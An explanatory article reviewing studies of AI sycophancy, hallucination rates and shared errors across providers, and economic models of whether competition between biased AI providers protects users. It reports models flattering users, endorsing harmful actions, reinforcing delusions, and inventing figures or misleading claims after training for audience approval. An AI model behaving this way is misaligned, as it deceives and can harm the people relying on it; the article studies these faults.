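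Graders also favor models that resemble them. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family approved 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The bias persisted after the researchers controlled for accuracy, and it extended to similar models from other companies.

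### Models lean towards the user

The average rate of sycophancy across companies is also high, and sycophancy is closer than wrong quiz answers to what users complained about in April 2025. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases. The researchers also gave the models statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone. When a model clearly took a position, it endorsed the action 47% of the time.

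An average of 51% could include one model at 20% and another at 80%, in which case switching would help a great deal. Conlon and Schwardmann compared more models, sending the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Another AI model then counted the considerations for and against that leaning in each reply.

All 54 models offered more support than opposition. None was as one-sided as the extra-flattering chatbot in the researchers' experiment, and 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary one, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. So a user of those two OpenAI models could have found a somewhat franker rival, but not a neutral one.

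The models in the comparison have become slightly more sycophantic since 2024, but the increase is small enough that it could be due to chance (*p* = 0.136). At that pace, they would take about ten years to match the extra-flattering chatbot. Competition among the eight companies hasn't made their models rapidly more flattering, but it hasn't produced a neutral model either.

The method may understate how much the models differ. About a quarter of the replies contained no considerations on either side, and the researchers scored these as perfectly balanced, which moves every model's score towards the middle. They also rated only each model's first reply. Users often push back, and a model that starts out balanced may then shift towards the user's view.

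Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested how eight recent models respond to pressure from a simulated user, who exchanged five messages with each. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review presses the model to justify manipulating test data. In 94% of the failures, the sycophancy appeared after the first reply.

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) compares 17 models. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how much a model's stated confidence in a claim shifts with the opinion implied in the user's message. *SWAY* (2026) varies the firmness and grammatical form of the user's opinion. The papers use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a row.

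| Test | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues: conversations in which the model fails under pressure | Grok 4.6, 26% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 64% |
| *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*: sycophancy rate by model family | Gemini, 11% | Mistral, 40% |
| *Pander Score*: shift in confidence, current flagship models | Claude Fable 5, about 0 | GLM-5.2, 28 |
| *SWAY*: score on personal disputes, after a firm plain statement | Claude Haiku, 0.13 | Mistral, 0.70 |

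The gaps between models are wide enough for switching to matter, but results differ on which models are least sycophantic. Gemini was the least sycophantic family in one test, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most sycophantic model in another. The tests covered different models and situations, so both results could be right. The company's name isn't a reliable guide either, since Google's Gemma models were sycophantic 30% of the time in the test where Gemini's rate was 11%.

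The rate also varied by topic. In the 17-model comparison, it averaged 39% for questions about education, 32% for relationships and the workplace, and 7% for the environment. Someone who chose an assistant for its frank answers about the environment might find it less frank about education.

Some differences between models shrink when the user gives an order instead of stating an opinion. When given instructions, every model in the *Pander Score* test became much more likely to go along with claims it would dispute in ordinary conversation. *SWAY* found a similar result for personal disputes. Claude Opus scored 0.22 and Llama 0.53 after a firm statement, but 0.51 and 0.53 after an equally firm command. A user who switched from Llama to Claude would therefore have lost most of the benefit by phrasing requests as commands.

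Models from different companies also tend to back down when a user merely expresses doubt. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research by Laban and colleagues in which ten models changed their answers 46% of the time on average when asked "are you sure?" A customer who tests a rival model this way may find that it does the same.

Even a good comparison of models may not describe the products people use. Most researchers reach models through an API, which leaves out the hidden instructions and other features of the consumer app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) ran the same 1,000 prompts both ways with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and found that social sycophancy differed between the two. A model that scores low on sycophancy in an API test may still be more sycophantic in the app.

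### A new instruction or a new provider?

Pulipaka and colleagues' results suggest that a better instruction can reduce sycophancy as much as switching to a better provider. When they told the models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64% to 7%, and every other model's fell by at least 24 percentage points. But the replies became colder. In separate scenarios that tested whether a model acknowledged users' feelings and respected their choices, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 42%.

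Switching providers can bring the same problem. Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic model with ordinary instructions, but it failed 26% of the scenarios about feelings and choices, while the other seven models failed 5.5% or less. The researchers then tested a longer instruction, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, on four models. It lowered Gemini's sycophancy to 25%, slightly below Grok's rate with ordinary instructions, and none of the four failed more than two of the 110 scenarios about feelings and choices.

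The researchers had tuned this instruction by hand to their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere. They also built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that a DeepSeek model had failed, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use. But it seems all four companies could have made their models less sycophantic without making them cold. A user can also add a similar instruction to an assistant's settings.

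### How often models guess

Leading models differ even more in how often they admit that they don't know something. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measures this in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with difficult factual questions about fields such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or an admission that it doesn't know.

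In fall 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), with both models running at maximum effort.

If two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, the one that gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest will make about 24 errors, and the one with a rate of 4% will make about two. A wrong date or drug dose usually looks no different from a right one, so without a test like this, a user may not notice which model makes more errors.

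Models that guess less don't necessarily answer more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, on which Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with their hallucination rates, these scores imply that Gemini got about 59% right and 5% wrong, while Claude got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Claude's extra answers might be preferable where errors do little harm, as when a novelist is looking for ideas, but probably not for a pharmacist.

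The ranking changes quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score because it seldom guessed. By the following spring, Artificial Analysis listed a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 with the lowest hallucination rate, and by the fall a Google model had the lowest rate. A customer who moved to Anthropic in 2025 to avoid invented answers would have had reason to reconsider within months.

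This turnover is encouraging in one way, because three companies have done well on this fault within a year, so the ability to fix it doesn't seem to be limited to one provider. The test gives providers a commercial reason to try, since it penalizes wrong answers but doesn't penalize a model for saying that it doesn't know. Providers also don't seem to have gained much by training on the published questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public questions and on those the firm keeps private differed by only 0.2 points on average.

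### Why rivals turn out alike

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can pick up the same errors and gaps. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that when models from four companies were asked about the features of 300 writing systems, their answers differed from the expected ones in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts. The paper identifies web text as the one thing the four have in common. But large language models also have similar architectures and go through similar post-training, so the result doesn't show that the text is the cause.

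Spiro has a little more evidence that models absorb mistakes from people's writing. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters' errors varied by topic much as the models' errors do (a correlation of 0.87). But he compared only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in the later period.

Preference training is the most commonly suspected cause of sycophancy. People tend to reward agreement, so companies that train on their ratings could all end up with agreeable models without copying one another. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) favor this explanation in *An Echo Chamber of One*. They argue that sycophancy is a general property of current models, since it appears in models from every leading company.

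Preference training can't be the whole explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* challenges that explanation in its title and follows sycophancy through successive stages of training, starting with the base model. Pulipaka and colleagues also cite experiments in which models became sycophantic even after researchers had carefully filtered the training data. If other stages contribute, a provider that stopped training on thumbs-up clicks might still have a sycophantic model. The details of how each company trains evidently matter too, because preference training is common across the industry, yet Mistral's rate was more than three times Gemini's in the 17-model comparison.

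A popular leaderboard such as LM Arena could also make models alike by giving every company the same target. In the 17-model comparison, 12 models had LM Arena scores, and the higher-ranked ones were markedly less sycophantic, the opposite of what one would expect if votes strongly rewarded sycophancy. But the higher-ranked models are also more capable, and capability may reduce sycophancy by more than the votes increase it. A fair test would compare equally capable models whose developers had put different amounts of effort into winning votes.

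A company can also train its model on answers from a rival's model, which could pass on the rival model's mistakes and style. Goel and colleagues note that developers increasingly use models to label training data and score other models' answers, which could have the same effect. The evidence that such training causes shared mistakes is thin. The most suspicious case in Kim and colleagues' data involves a Google model and one from the company Writer, which gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. One may have learned from the other, or both may derive from a common model, but their answers aren't enough to tell which happened.

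### Where switching helps

Switching providers helps most with guessing. The leading models differ widely in how much they guess, a public test measures the difference, and a provider that does well can advertise its score. The main obstacles are that few users know about the test and that its results soon go out of date.

Switching helps less with ordinary factual mistakes. A more accurate model makes fewer of them, but switching between equally accurate models mostly replaces one set of mistakes with another. Using both models is more useful, because the user can check the answers on which they disagree. In the example with models A and B, those disagreements would reveal 14 of A's 20 mistakes. To catch the other six, the user would need a source that isn't a language model.

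How much a user gains by switching to a less flattering model depends on what they use it for. Someone who asks whether claims are true could gain a lot by switching from GLM-5.2 to Claude Fable 5. There is less evidence to guide a user who wants an honest opinion about a family quarrel, because the tests disagree about which model is best and the frankest one may be cold. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, models failed most often in conversations about family and friends.

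Switching to another chatbot is a poor remedy for a person who is developing delusions. In a test described by Au Yeung and colleagues, all the models reinforced users' delusions to some degree and offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one. Larger models did no better. A person in this state is also unlikely to look for a chatbot that disagrees with them.

Competition gives the least protection to people who don't choose the model. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every employer had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job and correctly ranked low. But an applicant whom one model underrates can't count on the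 next employer's model to rank them higher.

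## When can competition between flawed models protect the user?

Two flawed models can sometimes protect a user as well as one good model if they are biased in different directions. Suppose two rival drug companies each have a chatbot that promotes the company's own pills to doctors. Each company would rather see a doctor get honest advice than prescribe its rival's pills. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea and proves that, under certain conditions, competition serves a user almost as well as a perfectly aligned model, one designed purely to serve that user.

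### How opposite faults cancel

In the mathematical model, a user has to choose an action, such as which drug to prescribe. The best choice depends on facts the user doesn't fully know, which the paper calls the state of the world. Several providers offer AI models that have useful information about it. The game has three steps:

1. Each provider commits to a model, which fixes how it will respond in any conversation.
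2. The user learns how all the models behave, talks to them and chooses an action.
3. The user and every provider receive a score (their utility), which depends on the action and the state of the world.

The providers care only about what the user ends up doing. They earn nothing just from being the one the user consults.

The main condition concerns the providers' scores as a group. At least one weighted average of them has to match the user's own scores closely. (The set of all such averages is called the convex hull.) In symbols, for every action *a* and state *y*,

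|*w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub>(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>*U*<sub>k</sub>(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

Here *u* is the user's score, and *U*<sub>1</sub> to *U*<sub>k</sub> are the scores of the *k* providers. The weights *w* can't be negative and must add up to one. The constant *c* shifts the whole average by the same amount, which doesn't affect anyone's choices, and *ε* is the largest mismatch allowed. The condition can hold even if every provider's scores are far from the user's.

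In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot which accounting software to buy. An honest recommendation is worth 1.0 to the user. A plug for firm A's or firm B's product is worth 0.8, and so is a flattering answer that praises the spreadsheet the user already has. Each firm values the answers as the user does, except that it adds 0.5 to a plug for its own product and subtracts 0.5 from a plug for its rival's.

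| Answer the user follows | User's score | Firm A's score | Firm B's score | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest recommendation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Plug for A | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Plug for B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Flattery | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Flattery, if both firms add 0.5 for it | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

(The paper keeps all scores between 0 and 1. Halving every number in the table would do that without changing the argument.)

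In the first four rows, equal weights make the two firms' biases cancel, so the average matches the user's scores exactly. If the user relies on A's model and it plugs A's product, B scores 0.3. B can raise its score to 1.0 by offering an honest model, which the user will switch to because it raises their own score from 0.8 to 1.0. A would respond to a plug for B in the same way. Honest advice is therefore the only stable outcome, even though each firm would have preferred to plug its own product.

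Suppose both firms add 0.5 for flattery, perhaps because flattered people use chatbots more. Flattery then scores 1.3 under any weights that add up to one, while the honest answer still scores 1.0. Changing *c* can't reverse that order. The best choice of *c* leaves the average 0.25 too low for the honest answer and 0.25 too high for flattery. Competition fails here too, because each firm scores 1.3 when both models flatter, and a firm that won the user with an honest model would score only 1.0.

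Competition can still protect the user when the condition fails. If only A gains from flattery, flattery's equal-weights average is still too high, at 1.05. But B scores 1.0 when the user gets an honest answer and 0.8 when the user follows A's flattery, so B will answer honestly. Subscription revenue, which the paper leaves out, could have the same effect even if both firms gain from flattery. Honesty would then lower B's score by 0.3, but B would still come out ahead if winning the customer brought in more than that.

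It also matters whose flattery a firm profits from. If A gains when people spend the evening with A's chatbot and loses when they spend it with B's, flattery works like promoting the firm's own product, and the two firms' interests can cancel out.

### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues proved three results about Nash equilibria, which are situations where no provider can raise its score by changing only its own model.

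- In the first, the user consults every model. If a perfectly aligned model could teach the user which action is best, the user does almost as well in every equilibrium.
- In the second, an aligned model only has to teach the user roughly how good each action is. In exchange, the user follows a fixed routine of reporting honest estimates in every round of conversation and then choosing at random, with better-looking actions more likely. Small differences in what the user learns then cause only small changes in behavior.
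- In the third, the user evaluates all the models and then uses only the best one, as a company might when it signs a contract. The user does almost as well as with a perfectly aligned model, however much or little such a model could teach.

In the first and third results, "almost" means a shortfall of at most 2*ε*. The second result adds losses for imperfect estimates and for sometimes choosing an inferior action. It also requires the user's information and the models' information to overlap enough that having either one makes the other less useful.

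The third result has a short proof by contradiction. Suppose the user were doing worse than with an aligned model by more than 2*ε*. Any provider could then win the user by offering the aligned model. In an equilibrium no provider gains from this switch, so every provider scores at least as well now as it would if the user had the aligned model. The same is true of any weighted average of the providers' scores. But one of those averages tracks the user's score to within *ε* in both situations, so the user can be at most 2*ε* worse off now, which contradicts the assumption.

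In the example where both firms gain from flattery, *ε* is 0.25, so the theorem guarantees the user at least 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. This guarantee adds nothing here, because even the worst answer is worth 0.8.

The providers also have to respond to each other. The paper illustrates this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defense lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The two lawyers' scores add up to the judge's, so their biases cancel. But if each lawyer acts as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no information would convict anyway. The defense lawyer mixes half of the guilty defendants in with the innocent ones, and the judge acquits them all. The judge then scores 5/3 on average instead of 2.

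A prosecutor who took the defense lawyer into account would gain by exposing the guilty. So opposite biases may not be enough to protect someone who asks two chatbots the same question. At least one provider has to notice what the other's model is doing and have a reason to correct it.

### How likely are faults to cancel?

Collina and colleagues suggest two main ways the condition could arise. One is direct commercial conflict, such as between drug companies. Each drug has one manufacturer, so one company's model's preference for its own drugs could offset the other models' preferences for theirs, as long as all the relevant companies take part.

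The other is random error. If every provider aims for the user's true interests but errs in its own way, the errors average out when there are enough models. The paper gives a formula for how many are enough. In the software example, a simple average of 254 independently trained models would have at least a 95% chance of coming within 0.1 of the user's score on each of the four answers. Fewer might be enough because the formula is conservative, but people choose among far fewer than 254 major providers. Those providers' models also share many mistakes and tend to side with the user, and averaging can't remove an error that all of them make.

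The researchers tested whether a combination of models can closely match human judgments even when no individual model does. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using one set of instructions and treated its scores as the "human" ones. They rephrased the instructions in 100 ways to create 100 imperfect imitations. The best weighted average of the imitations had about 52% less squared error than the best single imitation. When they used real people's average film ratings as the target, the reduction was about 71%.

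A simple average did much worse than the best weighted one, and on the film ratings it also did worse than the best single imitation. A user who averages several chatbots' answers therefore shouldn't expect this benefit. Competition doesn't require anyone to know the right weights, because they appear only in the proof.

In a third test, the researchers compared nine language models with individual people's answers to opinion polls. Combinations of models again matched people better than any single model did. None of these tests measured flattery. They also report average error, whereas the theorem depends on the largest error, so a combination that is close on 999 ethical questions and far off on one could score very well and still give a weak guarantee.

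The paper also simulates the competition itself in small games with up to six providers. The providers took turns offering a different model whenever this would both win the user and raise their own score. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicted, and often better. In most cases, the user gained significantly when a second provider joined the first. These simulations are a useful check on the mathematics, but the simulated user always knew exactly how much each model was worth.

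### What the user has to get right

Real users rarely have that knowledge. In all three results, the user draws correct conclusions from whatever the models reveal, and in the third the user also works out in advance how helpful each model will be. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this demands a lot of the user, and that finding an equilibrium is computationally hard even in simpler games. A business that can test models on its own work is closer to this ideal than someone asking for personal advice.

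Users also have to choose the model that serves them best. Suppose the person buying software feels, when choosing, that flattery is worth 1.1, although it is really worth 0.8. An honest model worth 1.0 can no longer win this customer. If the firms' average matched the user's feelings, the theorem would still hold, but it would guarantee something close to the flattering answer. In experiments, people often prefer an agreeable chatbot to a challenging one. That isn't always a mistake, since someone who has had a bad day may want comfort more than advice, but it becomes a problem when they act on the comfort as if it were advice.

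The researchers also assume that providers keep the model the user evaluated. This assumption fits models that developers leave unchanged after release. But a provider can change a product after customers have tested it, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. The researchers expect the assumption to fit less well as AI systems remember more and change over time.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the user, not the people whom the user's requests may harm.

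### One model for everyone, or one for each user

The first paper assumes a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users with different preferences and compares two kinds of market. In a personalized market, a provider can offer each user a different model, much as a chatbot with memory responds differently to each regular user. In an anonymous market, a provider must offer everyone the same model, such as one that anyone can download.

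The condition for the personalized market resembles the earlier one. Each provider's score has to split into separate parts, one for each user's action, and for each user, some weighted combination of the providers' parts has to match that user's own score. When this condition holds, every user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned model that has only the information the providers share. Only some group of providers needs to meet the condition, so the guarantee still holds if a badly behaved provider enters the market.

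The same condition isn't enough in an anonymous market, as the paper proves with an example of two providers and two users. Suppose there are ten equally likely states of the world. A user scores 0.9 for the action that fits the true state, 0.1 for opting out and 0 for a wrong guess. A blind guess is worth 0.09 on average, so an uninformed user opts out.

Both providers know the true state. Provider 1 scores 1/3 if user 1 acts correctly and 2/3 if user 2 opts out. Provider 2 is scored the same way with the users swapped. If neither provider reveals anything, both users opt out and each provider scores 2/3. A provider that told everyone the truth would score 1/3. Both therefore keep quiet, and each user gets 0.1 instead of 0.9.

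With personalization, provider 1 can tell user 1 the truth and leave user 2 uninformed, which raises its score to 1. Provider 2 has the same reason to inform user 2. Both users end up informed, and each provider scores 1/3, less than if both had stayed silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to the known result that firms that can set a separate price for each customer undercut one another until customers pay little more than cost.

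New users can also make existing users worse off in an anonymous market. In another of the paper's examples, a provider tells its only user everything. When a second user arrives whom the provider would rather keep uninformed, it tells neither user anything, and the first user's score falls from 1 to 2/3. In a personalized market, existing users keep their guarantee no matter who joins.

An anonymous market can still work under the stricter condition that each provider's score is a weighted combination of the users' scores. For example, a provider that can reveal everything it knows has reason to do so if this is best for every user.

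To see how realistic these conditions are, the researchers used opinion polls again, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Adding more models improved the match with each group, but some groups were harder to match than others, and among political groups very conservative people were consistently the hardest. Errors were about 30% to 40% larger under the stricter condition, and many single models barely reflected the views of at least one group. Adding one or two more models helped a lot. The polls test only whether the models' opinions are varied enough to meet the conditions, because the models weren't competing for users.

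Personalization looks good in theory, but the proof assumes users pick whichever model helps them act best, even if another is more agreeable.

### Readers who like to be right

Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer studied customers who enjoy agreement in *The Market for News* (2005), an economic model of newspapers. They assumed that readers like stories that confirm what they already believe, but also dislike slant for its own sake. A newspaper that wants to please its readers then moves its report part of the way from the evidence towards their beliefs:

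slant = *φ* / (*φ* + *χ*) × (*b* − *d*)

Here *d* is what the newspaper's evidence shows, *b* is what readers believe, *φ* is how strongly they like having their beliefs confirmed, and *χ* is how strongly they dislike slant. If the evidence suggests that a mayor deserves 4 out of 10, readers believe the mayor deserves 8, and *φ* equals *χ*, the newspaper reports 6.

A second newspaper with the same readers also reports 6. Competition between the two lowers the price but doesn't make either more accurate, because an accurate newspaper would please these readers less.

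The result changes when readers disagree. Two competing newspapers then divide the market, and each slants towards one side, even beyond what most of its own readers believe. Someone who reads both can piece together a fairly balanced account, because they slant in opposite directions. Mullainathan and Shleifer concluded that variety among readers improves accuracy more than competition itself does. The condition in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* is similar, since rivals there help only if their biases differ.

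Chatbots weaken this remedy because they can slant each answer towards the person asking, whereas a newspaper prints the same story for everyone. The mayor's supporters and opponents can both get agreeable answers from the same model. A supporter who consults a second chatbot may well get the same slant, since it is responding to the same person. In that case, variety among users no longer gives any one of them access to opposing slants.

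The newspaper model and the personalization result lead to opposite conclusions mainly because their customers want different things. Collina and colleagues' users want to make a good decision, while Mullainathan and Shleifer's readers partly want to enjoy what they read. Someone who has a strong reason to want the truth when choosing a mortgage may want reassurance about a poem or a quarrel.

### Training a model to win an audience

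Neither theory explains how a provider finds out which answers win. In practice, developers often train models on people's choices. El and Zou similarly trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the choices of simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty people with different personalities, who each explained what they thought and picked a favorite. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

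After training, the model competed against its untrained version on new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages for misbehavior. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on 88 of 100 sampled messages. The results for text feedback were as follows.

| Task and model | Trained model's win rate | Misbehavior checked | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
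| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misleading claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. The increase for Qwen on social media is the largest in the table. The rate almost triples, but that is only about three more posts in every 100. Llama invented fewer figures on the same task after training.

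The findings also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more often. Misleading sales claims and populist campaign language increased again, but on average invented election figures did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

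Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Deception can explain little of that preference, because the share of misleading pitches had risen by only about 0.3 percentage points. Most of the appeal must have come from something else, such as a livelier style. The misleading claims seem to have been mainly a side effect of training for approval, so a developer might be able to remove them without losing many customers. The participants saw only the pitches, whereas a buyer who receives a watch case that isn't silicone can complain or return it. The researchers note that real users might punish invented claims in this way.

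The experiment is better evidence about training for approval than about competition. Each model learned from choices between two of its own messages, so a company with no rivals could train a model the same way and get the same side effects. Competition matters if it makes companies more eager to train models this way, and OpenAI's request for better use of user signals suggests that it can.

A provider can also refuse to help with such training. When the researchers tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company rejected the election task but allowed the sales and social media ones.

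### When businesses stand between the provider and the user

Many people use an AI model through another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this arrangement with one AI provider and several competing firms that build products on its model. The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer, then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. Each firm then decides how much further safety training to do, and finally the firms compete for customers.

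The firms pay when something goes wrong. If a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation, while the provider suffers none directly. In Tsoy's model, a firm's cost per unit of sales is

cost = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>*β*</sup>

The firm's own safety training is *k* and the provider's is *n*. The exponent *ρ* is less than one because the provider's general training helps less with a particular firm's work than the firm's own training does. The cost of accidents depends on *b*, and *β* determines how fast training reduces that cost. The term *a* represents the remaining costs.

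Competition makes the firms careful, because an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The agency counts all of that business as a gain, although much of it is a loss to other agencies. The firms therefore generally aim for more safety than would maximize their combined profits. In an illustration with five agencies offering fairly similar services (Tsoy's measure of similarity set at 0.5, and *β* at 1), they aim for about 50% more than that level.

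The provider has a weaker incentive. Its training makes every agency's chatbot safer, but it earns money from this only through fees, and each agency keeps part of the benefit when it negotiates. The agencies would gain as a group by paying for more safety work, but nobody arranges this because they negotiate one by one. Suppose that agencies pay a flat subscription and do some training of their own, the provider captures half of the benefit, and *ρ* is 0.5. The provider then does only a quarter of the safety training that would maximize the industry's profits.

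In that case the finished chatbots are no less safe, because the agencies do the remaining safety training themselves. This costs more, since five companies repeat work that one could have done for all of them. The danger is greater when the agencies rely entirely on the provider for safety training, because every chatbot is then less safe if the provider does too little. The provider won't always do too little, because competition among the agencies makes each of them willing to pay more for a safer model.

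More competition doesn't always help in this model. With more agencies competing, each one sells less, so each saves less money by making its chatbot safer and aims for a lower level of safety. A legal minimum for the finished product can raise that level, but if the minimum is too strict, agencies may stop using AI altogether.

Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it doesn't show whether a rival provider would do more. It also leaves out catastrophic risks and covers ordinary accidents that cost the downstream firm money. If a travel agency's chatbot praises travelers' bad itineraries, that may cost the agency nothing. In the formula, *b* would then be zero, and neither the agency nor the provider would have any reason to spend money fixing the chatbot.
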